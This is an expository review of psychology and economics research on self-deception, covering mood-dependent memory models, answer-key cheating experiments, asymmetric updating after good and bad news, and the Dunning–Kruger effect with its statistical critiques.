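*Fragile Self-Esteem* (Kőszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka, 2022) models how a person's self-view affects which memories come to mind. It draws on evidence that people remember more good events when they are in a good mood and more bad events when they are in a bad one. In one study, happy or sad music changed which events people recalled from their own lives. In the model, a person who thinks well of herself feels good and remembers her successes, which confirm her opinion, while someone who thinks badly of herself remembers her failures.

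In their model, every past result is either a failure, which counts as 0, or a success, which counts as k. The number k measures how much success matters to her. Her mood is k times the share of results that she currently thinks were successes. In their main example, the chance that she recalls a particular result is proportional to:

1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance between the value of that result and her mood. Her new opinion of herself is the share of successes among the results she recalls.

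Suppose half of her results were successes and k is 4. If a bad day leaves her thinking that only 40% were, her mood is 1.6. That is 1.6 away from failures and 2.4 away from successes, so she recalls failures more easily, and only 34% of the results she recalls are successes. This lowers her mood further, and her estimate falls to 27%, 18%, 12% and 8% before settling at 7%. If she had started just above 50%, her estimate would have risen to 93%. Both final estimates are far from the true 50%, but each persists because it leads her to recall mostly the results that support it.

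If a person's estimate is 93% and she has a setback, it will return to 93% as long as it stays above 50%. If it drops below 50%, it will keep falling to 7%. Her record has barely changed, but she now recalls failures that were already in her memory.

The same calculation shows how the tipping point depends on her real record.

| Real share of successes | Stable low view | Tipping point | Stable high view |
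|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 40% | 4% | 68% | 88% |
| 30% | 3% | none | none |

When half of her results were successes, it takes a drop of 43 points to destroy her high opinion of herself. When 40% were, it takes 20 points, and when 30% were, no high opinion can last. But if success mattered more to her, with k at 6 instead of 4, her opinion could settle at 91% even with 30% successes. Kőszegi and colleagues prove more generally that people judge themselves almost correctly when success matters little to them, and end up either much too confident or much too doubtful when it matters enough.

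Selective recall in this model does not depend on wanting a particular belief. It can keep a capable person at 7%, a belief she presumably does not want. Kőszegi and colleagues use this to explain impostor syndrome, in which successful people think they are less able than their record shows. Motives matter when people try to protect a high opinion of themselves that they sense could collapse. For instance, an unemployed man may read job advertisements endlessly and never apply, because a rejection might destroy his high opinion of himself. People whose high opinion has the least support have the most reason to protect it this way.

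In the model of Kőszegi and colleagues, people oddly trust their self-view even though they know it could collapse. Kőszegi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who fully understood how her mood affected her memory could work out her real record, but they reply that people in a low mood cannot take such reasoning seriously, even if they can follow it. So this model also requires people to take their memories more or less at face value, though not because they are unaware of the bias.

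Roy-Chowdhury (2024), in *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, tested these ideas with data from a study that had followed pupils in Baltimore since 1982 and repeatedly asked them for their latest mathematics grade. In spring, about two months after the report card, roughly 70% remembered the grade correctly. In autumn, after four or five months, only about half did, and the errors were more flattering. The same pupil was about 50 percentage points more likely to misremember the lowest grade than the highest.

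Prati and Saucet warn that remembering good news better than bad is not alone evidence of a motive. A pupil who has simply forgotten a poor grade and guesses an average one also makes a flattering error, and such errors become more common as time passes. Roy-Chowdhury therefore also fitted a statistical model in which pupils' self-esteem could influence what they remembered. The estimates suggest that it does, and that a poor report card affects self-esteem for two or three years. They also suggest that an unrealistically high opinion of oneself is more fragile in low achievers, as Kőszegi and colleagues predicted. However, this last finding comes from the fitted model, not from a count of pupils whose confidence collapsed.

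## Experiments on how people take bad news about themselves

The overconfident manager could blame her team, and the Baltimore pupils had months to forget a poor grade. In a laboratory, researchers can rule out both by helping people get a flattering score and then, a few minutes later, showing them scores they earned without help.

### An answer key and three honest tests

Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, gave 71 people four tests of ten general-knowledge questions each, such as which is the only mammal that truly flies. Each correct answer earned 25 cents. On the first test, about half had the answers printed at the bottom of the page. Their instructions allowed them to check their answers but asked them to do their own work. Most outsiders who read about the experiment described this group as cheating, dishonest or something similar.

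Nobody had an answer key for the other three tests. Before each one, people looked through the questions, so they could see that the answers were missing, and predicted their score. Then they took the test, marked it and found out how accurate their prediction had been.

On the first test, the key group reported an average of 7.89 correct answers, compared with 4.51 in the control group. The table shows the later results.

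| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key group, predicted | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Key group, scored | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Key group, excess | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Control group, predicted | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| Control group, scored | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Control group, excess | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The key group's excess decayed after each honest score. By Test 4, after only two disappointing results, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

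Even at the start, people did not fully trust their first score. The key group scored 3.38 points more than the control group on Test 1 but predicted only 0.82 more for Test 2, so on average they credited themselves with about a quarter of the extra points. The control group also overestimated its scores slightly. After subtracting that, the key accounts for 0.88 points of overestimation on Test 2, 0.37 on Test 3 and 0.25 on Test 4. Chance and colleagues compared each group's predictions only with its own scores, so they did not test whether these differences between the groups were statistically significant.

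The excess came mainly from people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring inflated but sincere self-views. They predicted scores 1.74 points too high on Test 2 and 1.00 point too high on Test 3, while the rest of the key group showed no clear excess. Scores on a second scale, which measures the wish to impress others, did not predict who would expect too much.

In a second study, with 148 people, the group given an answer key got another one on Test 3. They predicted scores that were 0.51 points too high on Test 2 and 0.47 points too high on Test 4. Chance and colleagues conclude that the second key revived self-deception and cancelled what people had learned from Test 2.

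The evidence for this revival is weaker than the evidence for decay. People could see the second key when they predicted their Test 3 score, so the study did not measure whether their opinion of themselves had fallen in between. The 0.47 is also close to the 0.42 that the first study found on Test 4 among people who had used a key only once. The first study treated 0.42 as complete decay and the second treated 0.47 as revival, but the second could detect smaller effects because it had 80 people in its key group, compared with 36 in the first. Subtracting the control groups' errors gives the revival some support, since it leaves 0.56 in the second study and 0.25 in the first. A direct test would give a second key to only half of the people who had used the first.

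Both studies build on *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, which the same four researchers published in 2011. In those earlier experiments, people who had used an answer key overestimated how they would score on a further test, even when accurate predictions earned them money. Other people, who only imagined taking the tests, expected to cheat but did not foresee that they would then overrate themselves. Each person made only one prediction, so the 2011 results show how the inflated view arises but not how long it lasts.

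### Other reasons for predicting too much

A person who reads "bat" next to the question about flying mammals may think "I knew that" without any wish to be clever. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It would make her overrate her knowledge, but this would not be self-deception, because she would have no motive for it. The control group does not rule out hindsight bias, because its members saw the answers only after giving their own.

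In *Cheaters claim they knew the answers all along*, Stanley, Stone and Marsh (2024) gave some people an opportunity to cheat and showed others the correct answers. Those who could cheat were more likely to claim later that they had known the answers all along. Seeing the answers therefore does not fully explain these claims, although someone who looks up an answer may already have guessed it correctly.

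Another way to limit hindsight is to use questions whose answers nobody could have known. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, showed 47 Chinese students pictures of red dots and gave them six seconds to judge which half of each picture held more, or whether the halves were equal. The numbers were so close that students had to guess. For the first ten pictures, 25 of the students could see the answer in a corner of the screen. On average, they predicted 33.8 correct answers on the next 50 pictures, while the control group predicted 27.0. Both groups then scored about 20. Hindsight is less likely here but still possible, because a student who saw that the answer was "left" might feel that the left side had looked fuller anyway.

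People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have recently seen. This effect, known as anchoring, can also raise predictions without any motive. The group with the key in the American study had just written down scores of around 8, and the control group scores of around 4 or 5. As a check, Chance and colleagues suggest letting people watch somebody else use a key and then predict that person's next score. If they also predict too high a score for a stranger, the wish to think well of themselves cannot be the reason. The 2015 studies did not include this check.

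Saving face is a less likely explanation. Predicting a much lower score on Test 2 might have looked like a confession, but people had seen the new questions and could say they just didn't know those answers. The payments for accuracy in 2011 also meant that pretending could lose people money.

Some increase would be reasonable. A woman who used the answer key for a few questions and answered the others alone cannot be sure how many she would have got right without it, so her high score is weak evidence that she is good at the test. The experiments are good evidence that people do not allow enough for help they know they had. There is weaker evidence that they do this because they want to think well of themselves, and it rests partly on a questionnaire that 36 people in the key group filled in.

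### Whether the answer-key results are reliable

Readers have a further reason for caution, because journals have retracted other work by two of the researchers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published evidence that someone had fabricated car-mileage data in a 2012 paper on honesty pledges. Gino and Ariely were both co-authors, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely had obtained the data from an insurance company and denies fabricating them. In 2023, the blog presented evidence of tampering in four papers by Gino, including a different experiment in the 2012 paper. Harvard's investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, journals retracted the other three papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing.

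Neither answer-key paper is among those four, so the findings do not show whether the answer-key data are sound. Some of Gino's co-authors set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record who had collected the data for their joint papers. Such a record can identify the source of the data but cannot establish that they are accurate. No forensic audit of the answer-key data appears to have been published.

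Independent replication is therefore more informative. The dot experiment by Liu and colleagues used a different task in a different country and produced the same inflated predictions. In a second experiment, 40 students worked without feedback, and those with the answer key again predicted more than those without it (34.0 against 27.5). So there is evidence that an answer key raises people's expectations even without the papers by Gino and Ariely. But the samples were small, and the follow-up studies on decay come from the same laboratory. A large replication by several teams, with the analysis fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

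### Vague messages and real scores

The second 2019 experiment, with 93 students, also tested bad news. After the first ten pictures, some of them got a one-sentence message that their score was low. This removed the effect of the key. Students who had used the key and got the message predicted 23.4 correct answers on the next test, slightly fewer than the 24.9 that the control group predicted after the same message.

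The message was also misleading. Students with the key had answered 5.9 of the ten questions correctly, against 4.3 for those without it, but after the message they put their own score at only 4.6. People determined to protect a good opinion of themselves would have been unlikely to accept the message so easily. But it came before they had estimated their first score, so it may have stopped a high opinion from forming, which could be much easier than lowering one they already held.

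Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, delayed the bad news until after the second test in a series of four. In their main experiment, 79 students took the series three times. Each test had 20 pictures of dots, and students earned a small payment for every correct answer. In every series, 38 of the students had an answer key for the first test. In one series, students got no feedback. In another, a message after the second and third tests told them that they had scored below average. In the third, they learned their actual scores.

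The control group also overestimated its scores, so the effect of the answer key is the key group's overestimate minus the control group's, in points out of 20.

| Feedback after Tests 2 and 3 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| "Below average" | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Actual score | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Without feedback, the effect of the key lasted through the whole series. The vague message lowered everyone's predictions, but students who had used the key still expected higher scores than the others. After a single actual score, most of the effect was gone. A student who hears that she is below average can decide that the average was high, but a score of nine out of twenty leaves less room for interpretation.

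The same students took part in all three series, so what they learned in one could affect the next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the vague messages may have made the real scores more effective. The predictions for Test 2 suggest some influence between series, because they differed even though students had not yet received any feedback in the series they were taking. The key group predicted 13.8 in the series without feedback, 13.0 in the series with vague messages and 10.4 in the series with real scores.

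A smaller experiment in the same paper had 64 students and did not pay them for correct answers. By Test 3, the effect of the answer key was too small to detect, even without feedback. On Tests 3 and 4, students who had used the key still overestimated their scores by about three points, as did students who had never seen one. This remaining error looks like ordinary overconfidence, which lasted in both groups because nobody told them their scores.

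### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Honest scores add new evidence against a belief, but researchers can also withdraw the evidence that produced it. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard did this in a 1975 experiment on what psychologists now call belief perseverance, in which a belief survives after a person learns that its basis was false. They asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones, then gave each person a score. The experimenters had made up the scores and assigned them in advance, and they later explained this to everyone.

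People accepted the explanation that their scores on a task had been invented, but they still judged their ability partly by those scores. Those told they had succeeded rated themselves higher at the task than those told they had failed rated themselves. In a second experiment, observers who saw someone receive the false score and then the correction kept similar mistaken impressions of that person.

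The beliefs clearly persisted, but a wish to think well of oneself cannot be the main cause, because the people with invented failures kept an unflattering view of themselves and the observers had little at stake. More likely, people look for reasons as soon as they hear a score. A woman who hears that she is good at recognising real notes may remember that friends confide in her, and she still has that memory after the experimenters withdraw the score. Her belief has then helped create its own support, so it sustains itself without self-deception.

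Ross and colleagues also found that people generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the correction included a description of the perseverance effect. Knowing about the effect helped the participants, although it did little for Elga once he left his office. The participants were new to the task and had held the false view only briefly.

### Whether people discount bad news

People might keep a flattering view of themselves by giving bad news less weight. Asymmetric updating means revising beliefs about oneself more after good news than after equally informative bad news. To test for it, researchers need to know how informative each piece of news is.

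Suppose a woman receives signals about whether she is in the top half of her group, and each signal is right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, good news should multiply her odds by three and bad news should divide them by three. If she starts at 50%, one piece of each should bring her back to 50%. If she only halves her odds after bad news, she ends up at 60%. After five pieces of each, she would be 88% sure of being in the top half, even though her evidence was balanced.

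Markus Möbius, Muriel Niederle, Paul Niehaus and Tanya Rosenblat gave four signals of this kind to each of 656 undergraduates who had taken an IQ quiz, and asked them to state their belief again after each signal. The students' beliefs moved too little after both good and bad news, which economists call conservatism, and they moved less after bad news than after good. Conservatism slows learning, and the asymmetry also pushes people's beliefs about themselves upward.

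David Eil and Justin Rao found a similar pattern in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011). They ranked people in small groups by intelligence or by how attractive others found them, and told each person whether he or she ranked above or below another member. After good news, people revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but after bad news they revised them less, and more erratically. The asymmetry disappeared when the ranks were based on arbitrary numbers instead of personal qualities.

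Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Good news and bad news are still news* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared news about people's own performance with news about neutral facts. People deviated from Bayes' rule in much the same way with both, so a wish to think well of themselves could not explain the deviations. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning found that people gave more weight to good news in some studies and to bad news in others, while other studies showed no clear difference.

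In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022), Christoph Drobner suggested one reason why the experiments disagree. Some of his subjects expected to learn their true result on an IQ test soon, and others expected never to learn it. Only those who expected never to learn it gave good news more weight than bad. We would expect this if people weigh the pleasure of a flattering belief against the disappointment of losing it. If so, people would discount bad news most where nothing will later correct them. But one experiment does not resolve the conflicting results, and asymmetric updating is still too unreliable a finding to explain by itself why self-deception persists.

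### What is left a month later

Most of these experiments end within an hour or two, but the one in Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020) lasted a month. His subjects took an intelligence test in groups of ten. He then told each subject whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. He asked some subjects right away how likely they thought it was that they were in the top half, and asked others a month later.

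Right after the test, bad news lowered people's opinion of themselves. A month later, that effect had largely faded, while the effect of good news had lasted. People who had received bad news were also worse at recalling their feedback. Measuring self-views only in the first hour would have missed this recovery and made it look as if feedback corrects an inflated self-view.

Prati and Saucet's warning about memory also applies here, because people who have simply forgotten bad news may guess that it was good. But Zimmermann also found that rewards for accuracy weakened the pattern. A reward cannot restore a lost memory, so participants must still have been able to recall at least some of the bad news. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's assumption that people make an unwelcome memory less likely to come to mind without erasing it.

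The subjects in this experiment heard their bad news only once. Somebody who gets a poor result every week has less time to recover between results, and the answer-key experiments suggest that repeated scores earned without the key do lower expectations. But no one in those experiments came back a month later to make another prediction.

### Whether people blame something else

The tests so far gave people little to blame except themselves. Three experiments added an outside factor to test whether overconfident people misjudge it in the way Heidhues and colleagues predict.

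Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gave an IQ test to 171 men, mostly students in Bonn, and asked a week later how they thought they ranked. Of these, 79 overrated themselves, by an average of 29 percentiles, another 79 underrated themselves, and 13 were right. Each man then tried to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. He had four attempts, and after each one he saw a payoff. Apart from a small random element and some constants that make no difference here, it followed this formula:

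payoff = 28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × (distance between guess and number)

Rank runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A man who did not know his rank could attribute a low payoff to either a low number or a low rank. The experimenters gave everyone tables listing the payoff for each combination, so nobody had to do the algebra.

Suppose the number is 0 and a man correctly guesses 0 at first, but thinks he ranks ten percentiles higher than he does. His payoff is 2.86 lower than he expects. If he refuses to doubt his rank, he concludes that the number is about −1.9. When he guesses −1.9, his payoff falls, and he concludes that the number is about −3.2. His next estimate is −4.0, and with enough attempts he would settle at −5.5.

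The overconfident men did move in this direction. Their second guess was on average 3.7 too low, their third 4.2 too low and their fourth 4.5 too low. The increase in error from the third guess to the fourth could be due to chance, but the increase from the second to the fourth is unlikely to be. Men who overrated themselves more also ended further from the truth. Underconfident men guessed too high at first and then corrected about half of the error, as the model predicts. Overall, the errors of the overconfident men were about 40% smaller than the model implies.

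Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, used a much longer task. He recruited 128 people in California, ranked them by an intelligence test and asked how likely they thought each possible rank was. Forty-two of them gave no chance to their true rank or any rank below it, so they were as certain of their mistaken belief as the manager in the model. Each person then decided how much to invest in a project of unknown quality. The best investment matched that quality, but success also depended on the person's rank. They saw results from 1,000 periods and a report that used Bayes' rule to calculate what those results implied about the project for each rank they might have.

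The 42 overconfident people gradually became too pessimistic about their projects. In the last 400 periods they invested about 10 points too little on a scale of 0 to 100, while the others on average invested close to the best amount. If the overconfident people had kept their original beliefs about themselves and applied Bayes' rule to the project, they would have invested about another 6 points less.

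*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) used a task more like schoolwork. Its 189 online subjects took five short verbal tests, and a computerised marker gave them credit for only half of their correct answers. The subjects knew that the marker was inaccurate, but not by how much. After each test, they bid to take another with accurate marking. The bid showed how many correct answers they thought they could give, and so how harsh they thought the marker was.

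A subject who thinks she got six right, really got four and receives two marks will conclude that the marker accepts a third of correct answers rather than half. Overconfident subjects made roughly this mistake. After one test, they put the share at about 31%, while the other subjects put it at about 76%. The overconfident subjects' opinion of the marker hardly changed after that. A direct comparison of the first and last rounds shows no difference, and a statistical model that allows for their earlier beliefs puts the total decline at 5 percentage points. Each round, they also cut the time they spent on the test by 14 seconds more than the others did, although that estimate is imprecise. Even the 5-point decline may partly reflect the method, because if people worked less hard, got fewer marks and kept bidding the same amount, the calculation would wrongly show that their opinion of the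 marker had fallen.

In all three experiments, overconfident people underrated the outside factor. But they may treat a teammate differently from a number or a machine. Götte and Kozakiewicz describe an experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad in which participants judged both themselves and a teammate. Participants revised their beliefs more favourably about themselves than about the teammate, but did not blame the teammate for bad results. Marray and colleagues add that participants were too generous to the teammate as well. A manager who likes her team might therefore avoid the spiral that the model predicts.

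### Whether freedom to choose makes people worse

The model's most surprising prediction is that overconfident people end up more wrong when they can act on what they learn. Götte and Kozakiewicz tested this by changing the feedback in half of the rounds, so that the payoff on the screen always depended on a man's first guess, whatever he guessed later. In these rounds, the overconfident men's guesses stopped getting worse. Their second guess was 3.1 too low and their fourth was 2.7 too low. When the feedback followed their own guesses, their fourth guess was about 1.8 further below the true number.

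Özyılmaz did not find that overconfident people end up making worse investments when their own choices affect the feedback they get. Half of his subjects saw the results of their own investments, while the others saw what a fixed investment of 100 would have produced. Halfway through, the overconfident people who saw their own results were about 8 points further from the best investment than those who saw the fixed one, but with only 42 people this could easily be chance. By the last decision the gap had disappeared. Marray and colleagues had no comparison group whose choices could not affect the feedback, so their experiment cannot show whether that influence matters.

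The two results may differ because people learned different amounts about themselves. Özyılmaz's overconfident subjects lowered their estimates of their own ability over the 1,000 periods. Those who saw the results of their own investments seem to have lowered them more, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. If the difference is real, the freedom to choose their investments misled them about the project but also helped correct their overconfidence.

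### Learning about oneself along the way

Many people in these experiments changed their minds about themselves, which the manager in the model never does. In Bonn, the overconfident men's average error about their own rank fell from 29.4 to 16.5 percentiles, although nobody had asked them to think about their rank during the task. When Götte and Kozakiewicz accounted for these changes, the model predicted the men's later guesses much better. Of Özyılmaz's 42 overconfident subjects, 22% came to admit that their true rank was possible, and the rest still ruled it out after 1,000 periods. But 13% of the people who had at first accepted their true rank as possible had ruled it out by the end.

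Part of the improvement in Bonn may only reflect regression to the mean. The experimenters classed a man as overconfident from one answer, and some men will have given an unusually high answer that day. Their next answer would probably be lower even if they had learned nothing. The same effect would make the underconfident men seem to improve, and their error did fall, from 20.2 percentiles to 6.

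Götte and Kozakiewicz ran a further condition that makes regression to the mean less of a problem, since it should affect beliefs about a stranger too. Another 155 men did the same task, but their payoffs depended on the rank of a stranger whom they had overrated or underrated. Of the men who had overrated the stranger, 27% corrected themselves completely, compared with 18% of those who had overrated themselves. Among men who had started too low, 18% corrected themselves completely about the stranger and 30% about themselves. Men were readier to revise their opinion of themselves upward than downward, though with about 75 men in each group the differences are imprecise.

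The men who had overrated themselves also ended up 1.1 further from the hidden number on their last guess than the men who had overrated a stranger. Both groups had the same kind of tables and feedback. But some of the men who had overrated a stranger also wrongly concluded that the number was low when their payoffs were disappointing because of the stranger's rank, though they had no obvious wish to think well of him.

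## Experiments on unnoticed incompetence and bias

The men in Bonn saw a payoff after every guess, so they could tell that something was wrong even when they blamed the wrong cause. In everyday life, people often get no such feedback. A woman who writes a report that nobody comments on has to decide for herself whether it is good, and if she is a bad writer, she may misjudge it.

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that this happens in many fields because people need the same skill to do a task and to judge how well they did it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and see nothing wrong with them when she rereads them. The argument resembles Cassam's about stealthy vices, but it requires only ignorance, not arrogance or closed-mindedness. It doesn't require a motive either, so a poor writer who simply can't see her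 mistakes is not deceiving herself.

### Low scorers who thought they had done well

Kruger and Dunning tested undergraduates at Cornell University. In one study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Other students took a test of logical reasoning or grammar, or solved a set of card puzzles. Everyone then estimated their percentile, roughly the percentage of other students they had outperformed.

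The quarter of students who were worst at recognising good jokes ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th. The other tests gave similar results.

| Test | Lowest quarter, actual percentile | Lowest quarter, own estimate | Highest quarter, actual percentile | Highest quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
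| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On the grammar test, the low scorers thought they had answered an average of 12.9 of the 20 questions correctly, but they had answered 9.2. They were therefore overrating their own work, not just underrating their classmates. The top quarter estimated their own scores almost exactly but placed themselves too low in the class. Kruger and Dunning think these students assumed that everyone else had found the test as easy as they had. When these top students later saw some of their classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank.

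Kruger and Dunning think people can notice some of their weaknesses. A golfer who knows exactly how to swing a club may still hit his ball onto a parked car, and he will notice. To overrate themselves, people also need to know enough to come up with an answer that seems right to them, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. A writer for Nautilus (2026), introducing an interview with Dunning, describes dancing at parties for more than two decades and sometimes being mistaken for a professional. In a first class in house dance, the writer immediately realised that the other students were far better, because the writer could recognise good dancing without being able to do it.

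### How luck and optimism can produce the same graph

Psychologists call the pattern in the table the Dunning–Kruger effect. Critics object that the same pattern could appear even if low scorers judged their own ability as accurately as everyone else judges theirs.

Suppose half of a class usually gets 8 out of 20 on a test and the other half usually gets 12. On the day, luck adds 2 points to half of each group and takes 2 points from the rest. A quarter of the class then scores 6, half scores 10 and a quarter scores 14. Every student knows their usual score and gives it as their estimate. The students who scored 6 estimated 8, which is 2 too high, and those who scored 14 estimated 12, which is 2 too low. This is regression to the mean, which may also explain part of the improvement in Bonn.

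Now suppose that all the students are also slightly vain and add 2 points to their estimates.

| | Score | Estimate, knowing their usual score | Estimate, adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Middle half | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Highest quarter | 14 | 12 | 14 |

Everyone in this class overrates their usual score by the same 2 points. But in the last column, the lowest scorers' estimates are 4 points too high and the highest scorers' are exactly right, so it looks as if only the weak students lack insight.

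Kruger and Dunning knew that some regression to the mean was inevitable. They argued that it could not be the whole explanation, because regression alone should produce similar errors at both ends, and the lowest quarter's estimates were nearly four times as far off as the highest quarter's. But regression combined with a general tendency to think oneself better than average can also produce this difference, because the tendency increases the error at the bottom and offsets it at the top.

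Some critics have produced a similar graph by giving fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings, so the graph is poor evidence that low scorers have *less* insight than others. But this simulation does not show that real low scorers know how they did, since the fictional people have no insight at all.

Researchers have therefore looked for other tests. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) reasoned that if unskilled people know less about their own ability, their self-estimates should be less accurate even after allowing for regression and general optimism. Among 929 people who took an intelligence test, they found errors of about the same size at every level of ability, and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) traces this result to how the two researchers recoded people's answers about their own intelligence,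 and argues that the result is not evidence against the effect.

Dunning, replying to critics in The Psychologist, cited a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients. Thirty-six failed, but far fewer realised it. Passing did not depend on how classmates performed, so misjudging classmates can't explain the students' mistake, though general optimism still could.

### A lesson that let students see their mistakes

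The card puzzles provide stronger evidence because Kruger and Dunning changed the students' skill after the test. In each of ten puzzles, students saw four cards and a rule, and had to say which cards they needed to turn over to check the rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. A tempting wrong answer is A and 7, the cards that the rule mentions.

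The lowest-scoring quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 of the ten puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. A student who reasons the wrong way about every puzzle will probably reason the same way when she checks her work, so her answers will look right again.

After the test, the researchers gave a random half of the students a short lesson in this kind of logic and the other half an unrelated task. Everyone then marked their own answers right or wrong. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for the others. They cut their estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without the lesson raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

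Luck on the test cannot explain the difference, because the scores were already fixed. The lesson taught students how to mark that particular test, and the experiment compared only 19 low scorers with 18 others. Still, the result shows that not knowing the method had kept them from seeing their mistakes. It also counts against self-deception in this case. Students protecting a flattering belief would have looked for a way to dismiss the bad news, but these students accepted it as soon as they could see it.

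After the lesson, they lowered their estimate of their general ability by less, from the 55th percentile to the 44th, although their scores placed them around the 13th. Vanity is one possible reason, but they had also just learned how to solve the puzzles, so they could reasonably expect to do better in future.

In the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning invited the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of students back four to six weeks later. Each student marked five classmates' tests, which were typical of the whole group, and then looked at their own test again. The low scorers were worse at telling good tests from bad ones. They did not lower their estimates of themselves, and if anything raised them slightly. They could see that classmates had given different answers, but they couldn't tell whose were right. Their inflated view had survived both the delay and the new evidence. But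 there were only 17 low scorers, and nobody had told them their scores.

### Whether low scorers are less sensitive to their errors

If people start with high expectations and cannot tell exactly how they did, they should combine what they expected with what they noticed. Low scorers will then tend to overestimate their performance and high scorers to underestimate theirs, even if everyone reasons well. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tested whether this was enough to explain the effect.

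In their model, ε is the probability that a person is wrong about whether they answered a question correctly. A person with an ε of 0 always knows, and one with an ε of 0.5 might as well toss a coin. If we leave out lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, then:

chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − ε) × chance that it is right + ε × chance that it is wrong

Suppose that ε, the chance of misjudging whether an answer is right, is 0.4 for everyone. A student who gets 30% of the questions right will think that 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46% of her answers are right. A student who gets 90% right will think that 58% are. The first student overestimates her score and the second underestimates hers, though both are equally good at recognising their mistakes. In the full model, people also use Bayes' rule to combine such impressions with prior beliefs about their ability.

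Jansen and colleagues compared this version with one where ε is higher for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning's theory implies. The two versions make similar predictions except for people with very high or very low scores, so the researchers needed a lot of data. They adapted the original grammar and logic tests and gave each to about 3,500 people recruited online. When they sorted people into quarters, as earlier researchers had done, the two versions were hard to tell apart. When they looked at every score separately, the version with a varying ε fitted better on both tests.

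The statistical evidence for this difference is strong, but the difference is modest. By the model's estimates, a person who got 5 of the 20 grammar questions right misjudged the correctness of 43% of their own answers, and a person who got 15 right misjudged 38%. On the logic test, the figures were 46% and 39%. Letting ε vary reduced the squared prediction error by only 1% on the grammar test and 1.6% on the logic test, though much of the remaining error came from differences between people with the same score, which neither version is meant to explain. Low scorers seem to be less sensitive to their errors, but most of their overestimation would occur even without this difference. A smaller study, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had also suggested that prior beliefs and imperfect skill at judging one's answers explain poor self-assessment.

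The model also does not establish why low scorers learn less from their mistakes. Jansen and colleagues note that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs produces patterns similar to changing ε. Someone might therefore give the same estimate whether she cannot recognise her wrong answers or recognises them but discounts them because she is too sure of her ability, and she could be deceiving herself only in the second case.

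### Low scorers who heard the result

A test score can show people that they did worse than they thought, but low scorers may dismiss it. In *Emotionally Unskilled, Unaware, and Uninterested in Learning More* (2014), Oliver Sheldon, David Dunning and Daniel Ames tested students in professional schools on emotional intelligence, which includes recognising and managing feelings. The lowest scorers had little idea how poorly they had done. When they received their results, they were more likely than high scorers to say that the test was inaccurate or had little to do with real life, depending on which excuse was easier to make. They were also less willing to buy a book on the subject or pay for coaching.

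The students who scored low on emotional intelligence behaved differently from those who learned to solve the card puzzles. The puzzle solvers could see for themselves why their answers were wrong, while a low score on emotional intelligence is easy to dispute. If a man rejects the score because he is sure he understands people, and then turns down coaching that might have changed his mind, his belief helps to sustain itself.

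But Sheldon and colleagues could not separate this from other explanations. Their students got their real scores, so low and high scorers differed in more than the feedback they received. People who find emotions interesting may learn more about them, score higher and buy more books about them, whatever they think of their own ability. Some low scorers had also been unlucky and were right to doubt the result. A stronger test would be to give people of equal skill different scores at random and see who asked for coaching.

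### Seeing bias in other people

Skilled people can be biased too. A teacher who knows grammar perfectly may still mark a favourite pupil's essay too generously. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) introduced the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself. Participants read descriptions of several biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and rated how prone they and others were to each. Students rated themselves less biased than the average American and than their classmates, and travellers at an airport rated themselves less biased than the other travellers there.

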